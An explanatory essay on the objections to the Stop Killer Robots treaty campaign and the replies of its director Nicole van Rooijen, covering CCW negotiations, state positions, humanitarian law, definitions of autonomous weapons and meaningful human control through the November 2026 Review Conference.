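# Objections to the Stop Killer Robots treaty campaign and the replies of Nicole van Rooijen and her coalition

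## What the campaign asks for and who opposes it

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person decides to launch it and may choose the area and time, but its sensors and software determine what it hits. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since May 2014 but have not agreed on any binding rule on autonomy. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, now with 128 parties, whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons.

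Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for the treaty, dates from 2012 and has over 270 member non-governmental organisations working in more than 70 countries, according to Digital Watch's profile *Stop Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch is a prominent member. Nicole van Rooijen has been the coalition's executive director since January 2025. She came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. By her own account in Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, she spent more than 15 years there working on the protection of civilians in war. ICCR's speaker page *Nicole van Rooijen* lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan. She later headed the Red Cross's protection work for Asia and the Pacific, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director*.

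Van Rooijen runs the campaign's strategy and operations. Her own public statements tend to be short, and much of the campaign's detailed argument comes from other people. For example, the contact for its main 2026 policy paper is Elizabeth Minor, the head of policy. A reply from the coalition or Human Rights Watch is therefore not necessarily van Rooijen's own.

### The demands

In May 2025, as the UN General Assembly held its first meeting on autonomous weapons, van Rooijen called for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" them, Common Dreams reported. Such a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach.

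The campaign wants the ban to cover every system that people cannot meaningfully control. Its central standard, meaningful human control, requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. A weapon whose operators cannot foresee what will trigger a strike would not meet that standard. The campaign also wants to ban all anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that use sensors to target people. It objects to letting a machine pick out a human being from sensor data and apply force, so it would ban these weapons however much control people had over them, and even if they never made a mistake.

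Everything else would fall under rules that keep people in control, such as limits on what kinds of target a system may attack and on where and for how long it may operate. These rules would presumably cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles.

The campaign wants all this in a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates obligations for the states that join it, unlike guidelines or a political declaration. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, and that one year of negotiation would be enough. It proposed to begin from the "rolling text", a series of drafts setting out elements for a possible instrument. The drafts were written by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that worked on the subject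 until September 2026.

The paper acknowledges a difficulty with that proposal. The rolling text contains elements on human control but no ban on anti-personnel systems, which the campaign hopes to add during the negotiations. A government can therefore accept the text as a starting point without accepting that ban, which is one of the two the campaign wants.

### The rules on attack that already apply

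Everyone in this dispute accepts that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties to a conflict may fight, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules on attack come up constantly. To see how they differ, suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck beside a market.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The commander may aim at the truck and its military crew but not at the stalls or the shoppers. Attackers also may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military target. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

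Under the rule of *proportionality*, a commander must call off an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Striking a truck beside a market might be lawful at three in the morning but unlawful at noon, when the market is full. The law sets no formula for this comparison and leaves it to the judgement of a reasonable commander.

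*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians: checking that the target is what it seems, choosing the weapon and timing that will harm civilians least, warning them where circumstances permit, and stopping the attack if the situation changes.

Each rule requires a judgement about particular people and objects at a particular time. With an autonomous weapon, the commander must make at least part of that judgement before knowing exactly what the weapon will strike. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites this uncertainty as a reason for a new protocol. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR for its report *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for the lawfulness of an attack whatever the weapon. The United States agrees about responsibility but concludes that the existing rules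 are sufficient (discussed in a separate section below).

### Consensus and the veto

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal even when the other 127 agree. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives this as the main reason the talks produced so little in their first decade, and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting it. Diplomats also tend to propose a weak text when they know that one delegation will refuse a strong one.

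The consensus procedure has some merit because it keeps the main producers of a weapon in the negotiations, and a treaty they never join does not restrict their arsenals. But it also lets any of them block a treaty, which is a serious drawback when some would rather have none.

The campaign has pointed to a way around the veto within the convention itself. Under Article 8, one or more states can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agree (currently 65), a negotiating conference open to every country follows. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate by early September, 70 of them parties to the CCW, which would be enough for a majority. It is unclear whether all 70 would still agree to a conference if Russia and the United States openly objected, and their behaviour in November gives some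 reason for doubt.

### Where states stand

In August 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and over 70 ready to negotiate one from the rolling text. It puts the number opposed at about a dozen. Roughly fifty countries have taken neither side. The 130 are drawn from all UN members, not just the 128 parties to the CCW.

The other common measure of opinion is voting in the General Assembly, which has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The table gives the votes for, against and abstaining, and then shows how three of the states that Human Rights Watch accuses of obstruction voted in the full Assembly.

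| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |

The United Nations' official account of the 2025 vote, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, lists the states that voted against and those that abstained. India is in neither group, so it either voted in favour or cast no vote. In October 2026 a further resolution drew 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

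Of the three, only Russia voted no in every year in the table. The United States voted yes twice, then voted no in 2025 after a change of administration, while India moved away from outright opposition.

Campaigners often cite these totals, which show that concern about the weapons is nearly universal but are weaker evidence of support for a treaty. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly stressed an urgent need to address the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report. In 2025 it went further and called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not commit any state to negotiate. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while resisting a treaty in Geneva. The campaign's own figure of 130 is a better measure of support for a treaty, and it is 34 lower than the full Assembly's vote in favour in 2025.

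### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what should follow. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set the end of the year as the deadline for launching negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo XIV backed the call.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open treaty negotiations. By midweek, 98 states had spoken in support of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, gives a figure of around 100.

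Russia objected to the agenda, then blocked formal proceedings all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue in informal sessions. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors these meetings, described an earlier CCW session that also became informal after a similar Russian move. The United States proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

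Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats name the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as also resisting binding rules. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. Opposition to binding rules is therefore broader than the handful of states that campaigners usually name, and it includes several democracies with large arms industries.

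Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the last hours because they feared the talks would produce nothing. At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, the negotiators announced a compromise under which states will "elaborate" an instrument and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

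How much of a defeat this was depends partly on the point of comparison. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Van Rooijen's coalition lamented a "watered-down mandate". That description is fair compared with what the seven sponsors had asked for, but the outcome looks slightly better compared with earlier mandates. At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, states agreed to elaborate "possible measures", and the expert group's later mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument". The object is now an instrument. This progress took five years, and Russia and the United States keep the same veto over whatever the experts bring back in 2028.

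### Van Rooijen on the opponents' motives

In June 2025, Van Rooijen attributed these states' resistance to the pursuit of military superiority, economic interest and a belief in inflated claims about the weapons. She said they "oppose any form of regulation".

This description of motives is plausible, at least in part. The states that held out in Geneva include some of the leading developers of military AI, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News likewise describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing such weapons. Such an account can help a campaign predict who will object and what pressure might change their position.

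Opponents' motives do not settle whether their arguments are right. The United States may want to protect a military lead and still be right that existing law covers autonomous weapons, or that nobody has defined them well enough to write a treaty. Likewise, an opponent could say that many of the 130 supporters have no advanced arms industry and give up little by backing a ban, but this would not show whether the ban is a good idea.

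The remark about inflated claims is a partial exception, because it implies that the claims are false. One of them is that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. If that is true, believing it would be a respectable reason to oppose parts of the treaty. Van Rooijen's charge therefore depends on evidence about how the weapons perform, which the remark itself does not provide.

Her phrase about opposing "any form of regulation" also looks inaccurate now. In November 2026 the United States proposed guidelines, which are a weak form of regulation in the ordinary sense of the word. One could reply that five years of talks about optional rules is a way of avoiding rules, and a frustrated delegate in Geneva told NPR much the same. That may be right, but the disagreement with Washington is then about whether rules should bind and how soon. Saying that the United States rejects all rules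 misdescribes the position the campaign needs to defeat. The phrase is closer to Russia's conduct that week, though even Russia did not block the mandate to elaborate an instrument.

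## The objection that existing law is enough

In a working paper dated 4 November 2026, written for governments about to meet in Geneva, the United States argued against a treaty. Edwards (2026) summarised the argument in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States holds that IHL already applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, or that they require new prohibitions. If further rules would help, it argues, states can adopt and update non-binding ones more quickly than a treaty as technology and military practice change. It also objects that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify it.

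The United States explained its legal reasoning more fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. IHL places duties on states and people, so in the American view the commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody has to show that a machine can. A commander may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Someone sending a drone to attack the ammunition truck beside the market would have to consider how reliably the drone recognises such trucks, whether a crew could do the job instead, and how soon the truck will leave.

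Parts of that submission help the campaign. The United States called autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons", because people rely on them to select and engage targets. It wanted states to go beyond reaffirming IHL and spell out how the rules apply. It had even drafted articles in the two-tier form with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, though these would ban only weapons that IHL already forbids, such as those designed to target civilians. On treaty negotiations, it said only that the time was not right and that the expert group should first find out whether the law had gaps. Two years later, under a new administration, it holds that a treaty is unnecessary.

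The four steps are not equally strong. Nobody disputes the first. The demand for proof that the weapons are inherently indiscriminate asks too much, at least for rules on use. Protocols to the CCW already restrict mines and incendiary weapons without declaring either unlawful in itself, and the United States has joined both protocols. The demand is a stronger objection to an outright ban.

Guidelines are easier to revise than treaties. But the United States defines autonomous weapons by what they do rather than by technical criteria, so that its definition will not become obsolete, and a treaty could do the same. The United States also proposed spending five years on the guidelines, which weakens the argument that they would be faster than a treaty.

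Every treaty creates separate regimes for the states that join and those that don't. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains much of the modern law on attack, binds Russia but not the United States or India. Allies that fight together under different rules face difficulties. Guidelines avoid this problem only because they create no legal obligations.

### Where Russia and India differ

Russia told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it saw no convincing reason for immediate bans or for any "modernization or adaptation" of IHL, and it repeated this position in a submission the following year. It goes further than the United States, which wants states to explain in detail how the law applies, because it considers even talks aimed at "rules of behaviour" premature. In 2023 it told the First Committee that it opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium, according to the Convention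 on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

The United States and Russia also disagree about the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. The United States accepts these principles as a guide to new questions about autonomous weapons. Russia says they cannot be the sole basis for banning a weapon.

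India's objection is mainly about timing. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said India favours legally binding instruments in arms control as a matter of principle, but "much more work" had to come before meaningful negotiations. He could support a politically binding document in the meantime, and warned against parallel sets of rules, a concern the United States shares. In India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the government backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. For the rest, it wanted regulations that each state would implement, along with voluntary best practices.

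That ban would change little, since using such a weapon is already unlawful. Still, India has left itself room to join a treaty later. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) describes the country as "on the fence", which fits its gradual shift away from voting no. The campaign would be wrong to treat India and Russia as a single bloc.

### The scholars' case against a ban

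Two academic papers from 2013 made similar arguments before most governments had a position. In "Out of the Loop", Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher of the US Naval War College separated the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of a particular attack. They argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if its nature rules out lawful use. An autonomous system could lawfully hunt tanks in an empty desert or warships on the high seas, so autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. If a commander sends the same system into a crowded town, the ordinary rules on attack govern that decision.

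The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman were more concerned with whether a ban could work. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* they argued that automation develops gradually, with no obvious point at which a ban would begin to apply, and that the states most likely to obey a ban are not the ones to worry about. They preferred standards developed through state practice and weapons reviews. Their claim is more modest than "existing law is enough", because they expected existing law to need supplementing.

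Both papers responded to calls for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign now wants to regulate many of them instead. A system that attacks only warships at sea would probably fall under the campaign's proposed rules on human control and remain lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher's examples are therefore no longer arguments against its proposal, though the doubts about compliance remain.

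### What a weapons review would catch

Opponents of a treaty can also point to the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually check first whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. To review an autonomous weapon, they need results from tests in conditions close to those in which troops will use it.

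A drone might recognise tanks reliably in the desert but confuse them with tractors on farmland. A good review would catch the fault if the testers had tried the drone on farmland, and the reviewers might then clear it for desert use only. They could not stop a commander from launching it over farms anyway, and they would have to repeat the review after any software update that changed how the drone picks targets.

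Russia points out that Article 36 does not specify how states should conduct reviews or require them to publish the results. It concludes that national practice is sufficient and that a common mechanism is unnecessary. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, because outsiders cannot tell whether a review was serious.

Article 36 does not bind the United States or India. The United States carries out legal reviews under its own policy, and a Pentagon directive also requires senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. This is more than Article 36 demands, but a later administration can rewrite a directive. Human Rights Watch noted in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that reviews are a legal duty for many states, and it objected to wording in the rolling text that gave safeguards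 over a weapon's life cycle less weight than other provisions. The Stop Killer Robots coalition asked for the same change in *Box IV* (2026).

### "No law" and what a commander must know

Van Rooijen's broadest reply is that no international law governs these weapons. Taken literally, this is false, because international humanitarian law does. Her own coalition wrote in August 2026 that new weapons were threatening "longstanding principles of international law", which assumes that those principles apply. She probably means that no treaty deals specifically with autonomy in weapons, which is a defensible claim. But when she leaves out that qualification, opponents can correctly reply that existing law already covers these weapons.

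A better test of IHL is whether it specifies what commanders must know about an autonomous weapon, and how much control they must keep, before they launch it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. While it carries them, it may be a lawful target. If a commander launches a weapon then, but the weapon finds the bus after it has returned to civilian use, it may kill ordinary passengers. IHL requires precautions, but it does not specify how long the weapon may keep searching or how certain the commander must be that nothing will change.

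The United States would rely on due diligence, judged case by case. The ICRC would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and would ban weapons triggered by people. It describes these limits as additional to existing IHL, so the United States is right that the ICRC and the campaign want new law. But the bus case is a fairly good reason to think new law is needed.

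The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes a case from about 2024 in which ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The attack may well have been lawful if the field held only enemy soldiers able to fight, but nothing in that description suggests that the drones would have spared a soldier who was trying to surrender.

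### Who answers for a mistake

In an interview quoted by Lennon in *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, van Rooijen asked, "Who is accountable?" and suggested the manufacturer or the programmer. Her opponents mostly place responsibility elsewhere. Russia puts responsibility for the use of a system on the official who assigns its mission and orders its use, though it says developers and manufacturers also answer for their own decisions. The United States says a state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with these weapons, and individuals remain responsible for their own violations. It adds that automatic logs could make investigations easier.

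The answer is formally sound, but punishing an individual for a war crime generally requires proof of intent, or at least of recklessness. A commander who relied in good faith on a well-tested weapon has probably committed no crime when it hits the bus. This gap in criminal liability already exists when a guided bomb malfunctions. Autonomy is likely to widen it, because software will make more of the decisions that lead to a death, leaving fewer to people whose state of mind a court can examine.

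It is less clear that a treaty would close the gap. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that current proposals do not deal with enforcement when human control is absent. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but Russia and the United States already assign responsibility to people and states. A duty to field only weapons whose behaviour is predictable and traceable would do more, because investigators could then ask whether the commander had ignored the weapon's known limits.

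### Police and border guards

Van Rooijen also points to policing and border control. IHL generally does not apply there, so the American argument does not cover these uses. Human rights law still governs them, and it allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which is much stricter than the law of war. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with those standards.

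This is a good argument for acting early, since a weapon built for soldiers can end up with the police. It fits less well with the campaign's preferred starting point, the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. A protocol that only regulated use in war would not bind a border guard. A ban on developing anti-personnel systems would address this, because there would be no weapons to pass on.

### What the experts removed in September

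The expert group adopted its final report in the first days of September 2026. Human Rights Watch listed what had been removed from the text: references to design and development, ethical considerations and any international law other than IHL, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes, but did not say which cuts each state wanted.

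Several of these deletions affect the campaign's replies. Without human rights law, the text offers little support for the argument about policing. Without design and development, it no longer covers the stage at which states could have kept such weapons from being built. If the United States wanted that cut, it was inconsistent with its 2024 remark that autonomy allows designers to consider targeting issues while a weapon is still in development.

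The four deleted terms matter most. In August the ICRC had asked states to keep them, arguing that they helped put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. If so, a government that believes existing law is enough should have had little trouble accepting them, but some delegations evidently thought they added something new. Governments therefore disagree about what IHL requires a commander to know, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is already clear enough.

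The objectors have a fair point about vocabulary. "Explainability" comes from computer science and has no settled meaning in international humanitarian law (IHL). According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the terms in one paragraph, presumably including "explainability", as agreed under IHL.

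The chair had also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because the word implied a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Portugal's delegate reminded the room that the group was "not codifying or developing new international law". Codifying would mean writing down what IHL already requires, which would fit the American view of the law quite well, while developing it would mean adding limits like those the ICRC wants. The instrument that states have now agreed to draw up by 2028 could codify existing law or develop it.

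### The blinding-laser precedent

The coalition cites the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a case where states added specific law to general rules. IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but lawyers disagreed about whether deliberate blinding counted. A 1988 US Army legal opinion concluded that lasers used against people were lawful. Seven years later, states banned lasers designed to blind permanently, and the United States changed its policy to support the ban. The precedent is strong on the legal point because careful lawyers had applied the general rule and reached a result that governments then rejected.

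The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker guide to the politics. Hardly any army depended on these weapons in 1995, so armies lost little by giving them up. Armies already use autonomous functions, including for air defence, and the war in Ukraine has increased demand for them.

### A treaty without the main producers

If the main producers refuse, the coalition wants the others to go ahead without them. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless". One route is the majority request for a conference under Article 8, but the campaign doesn't mention that the conference must adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend and argue that the veto still applies. Willing states may therefore have to negotiate outside the CCW, as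 they did over anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s.

The 1997 landmine treaty is also the best available test of Anderson and Waxman's doubts about compliance. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but landmine use and trade still fell sharply, even among some states outside the treaty, so a ban without the major powers can change behaviour. The treaty was least effective where members faced a dangerous neighbour that had not joined. Russia later laid mines across Ukraine, the United States supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they feared Russia.

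Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to restrain in this way. A mine is easy to recognise, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a drone has an operator, because the same drone may fly with or without one depending on its software. A treaty among willing states could still bind their own forces, limit what their companies export and give other governments a text to join later. It would do little at first about Russian or American weapons. It would also create the separate regimes that Washington warns about, although the United States could prevent this by joining.

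## The objection that the weapons cannot be defined

A treaty needs a definition of the weapons it applies to, and opponents argue that nobody can write a good one. A broad definition covers guns and missiles that armed forces have used for decades, while one limited to "fully autonomous" weapons covers almost nothing that exists. According to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), some governments in Geneva still regarded a shared definition as a precondition for any progress in 2019.

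Russia has made both arguments. In 2019 it told the expert group that existing, highly automated systems did not belong in a special category needing urgent restrictions. Its own definition covers only fully autonomous unmanned devices, other than munitions, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. In 2017 it had complained that the discussion lacked working examples, which its strict definition would help explain.

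The ban that India backed in 2025 also covers only "fully autonomous" weapons. It is unclear how many weapons this would affect, since an operator nearly always sets some limits before launch. China proposed the narrowest definition in a 2018 position paper. Under that definition, a weapon had to be lethal, work without human control for its entire mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. No sensible army would buy such a weapon, so a ban on this basis would restrict China very little.

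The American definition is hard to reconcile with the objection. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability, after activation, to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is nearly the campaign's wording, and the Pentagon has used a version of it since 2012 to decide which projects need senior approval. A treaty definition would be harder to apply, because the parties would disagree about doubtful cases that a single department can settle by itself, and would suspect each other of cheating.

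### Four weapons

The table applies the campaign's definition to four cases. The last column is an inference from its published demands.

| Weapon | Does the definition cover it? | Probable treatment under the campaign's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile-defence gun | Yes | Regulate |
| An anti-vehicle mine | Doubtful | Regulate, or leave to the existing rules on mines |
| A loitering munition that picks its own target | Yes | Regulate if it hunts objects such as radars, ban if it hunts people |
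| Software that recommends targets to a person | No | Leave alone |

The best-known gun of this kind is the American Phalanx. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It searches for threats, evaluates them, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without input from the crew. It may fire at a crewed aircraft, but its sensors track the aircraft and not the pilot, so the ban on anti-personnel systems would not apply to it. Opponents are right that a broad definition covers weapons long in service, but the campaign's proposal would not ban every weapon the definition covers.

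Mines are harder to classify because, once armed, a mine explodes under whatever vehicle sets it off but may not "select" anything. Sari points out that selecting ordinarily means choosing between alternatives by some criterion, and a simple pressure mine only reacts to weight, whereas a mine whose sensors can tell a tank from a lorry does choose. Either kind may lie in the ground for months, which would breach any serious limit on how long a weapon may operate, so the campaign's rules could outlaw ordinary minefields by accident. Negotiators could avoid this by leaving mines to the CCW protocol that already restricts them. The Pentagon's directive also exempts mines.

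A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for hours and then dive on a transmitting radar without anyone choosing that particular radar. The campaign's rules would probably allow this if the user kept the area small and the flight short. They would ban the same aircraft if engineers fitted it with a camera and trained it to recognise people.

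Software that recommends targets applies no force itself, so Sari does not count it as a weapon. This is the least satisfying of the four results, because an officer who approves a recommendation after a few seconds has formally made the decision but may have exercised hardly any judgement. If a designer connects the software to a gun that fires unless someone objects within ten seconds, the combination is arguably an autonomous weapon. Conn (2025) argues that the number of interacting components makes it difficult to say when a system has passed from "human controlled" to "autonomous".

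### A function and not a class of weapon

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists who favour regulation, made a related criticism in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020). They argued that the campaign had modelled itself too closely on earlier ones, above all the campaign against landmines. Soldiers can recognise a landmine and governments can count and destroy it, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a tank or a ship, sometimes by changing only the software. Treating autonomy as a class of weapon therefore invites argument about what belongs to the class. Sauer instead proposes a general legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He considers this feasible, though diplomats would need new language and armies would have to give up something they find useful.

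The criticism was largely right, and the campaign's present demands come close to accepting it. The campaign's definition describes what a weapon does, and most of its proposed rules concern how people use it. The landmine model still helps with the ban on anti-personnel systems. The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". In August 2026 the ICRC proposed almost the same words for autonomous weapons, and added any weapon whose target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a match, represents a person.

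### A broad description with narrower bans

Elizabeth Minor gave the coalition's reply to the definitional objection in Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the expert group. She said the states' existing description of the weapons was sufficient. She urged them to keep it broad rather than restrict it further, and to leave any more work on a definition to the treaty negotiations.

This makes sense for a two-tier treaty, because the definition then determines only whether any of the rules apply to a weapon. If the definition covers the Phalanx, the navy has to observe some operating limits, which it probably observes already. Doubtful cases therefore matter much less than they would under a total ban, and the difficult part of the drafting becomes the list of prohibitions.

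Defining weapons by their targets is still difficult. Suppose a drone searches for motorcycles because enemy troops ride them to the front. Its target profile is a vehicle, but it will attack whoever is riding. The ICRC's wording may or may not cover this drone, and a government that wanted to keep it would say that it targets machines. Negotiators could settle the case with a sentence, but they would have to anticipate it and many others. This is still more manageable than defining autonomy, because the arguments concern particular weapons and what they do to people.

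### How much human control

The campaign also wants to ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control, which raises the question of what counts as control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the British coalition member Article 36, which is named after the rule on weapons reviews. Suppose an officer wants to send a loitering munition after radars in a valley. To have meaningful control, she would need to know what signals will trigger an attack and what else is in the valley. She would also have to end the search before that information went out of date and answer for the result.

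The expert group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. As the phrase suggests, the amount of control depends on the situation, so the officer could do less over open sea than near a town. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, listed what the draft of that summer would have required:

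- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on the scale of the operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements
- an assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission parameters
- a means of deactivating or neutralising the weapon

The officer in the valley would have to do much the same under either phrase.

Critics say that "meaningful" is too vague to enforce. It could mean approving every shot, or approving a search area in the morning and then leaving the weapon unsupervised. Russia argued in 2019 that the term had no real connection to law and only politicised the talks. In September 2026 it accepted that human control matters but said that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Pentagon's directive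 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which gives commanders considerable discretion.

This is a fair criticism of the bare phrase. But "context-appropriate" is no more precise and may be easier to abuse, because the state using the weapon will usually judge the context. IHL already relies on open terms, such as "excessive" in the rule on proportionality. The list of measures attached to such a standard makes it enforceable. An investigator with access to the mission logs could check whether the munition had a time limit and whether anyone could have called it back. Human Rights Watch seems to take a similar view. It asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack control, under either name, and said that describing the concept mattered more than the term. Russia's position is the real threat to enforcement, since it would let each state write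 its own list of measures.

States also disagreed about whether the requirement was new law. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair's December 2025 draft moved it from the section on existing IHL to the section on duties specific to these weapons. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye stated for the record that the requirement created no new legal standard and did not demand constant human control at every phase of use.

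Docherty asked that "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he spoke of "control and human judgment". If the report uses that order, a government could argue that automated control is enough, provided a person exercises judgment at some point.

### What states agreed in September 2026

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes lethal autonomous weapons systems, and each main word of the description has been disputed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", partly because it appears in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to delete it. Minor objected that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic. The same munition might kill a crew one day and destroy an empty truck the next. According to the United Nations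 transcript, Panama's delegate added that international humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

The compromise kept the word "lethal" but removed much of its effect. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), specified in a subparagraph that a weapon still meets the definition even if a particular use of it causes no loss of life. A later draft added "with lethal force" to the main sentence, and Israel welcomed the change.

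Human Rights Watch was more worried about the word "identify". The description refers to systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A government might argue that its operators identified the target when they programmed in what a tank looks like, so the weapon did not do all three. The December draft therefore stated that a weapon still counts when a human sets the target's parameters. A few observers told the chair in January that this did not solve the problem.

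Shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", he said, and not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A government therefore cannot exempt a drone that can hunt on its own by saying that it built the drone for human pilots. The description is also broad, as Minor had wanted, and covers the Phalanx and the Harpy.

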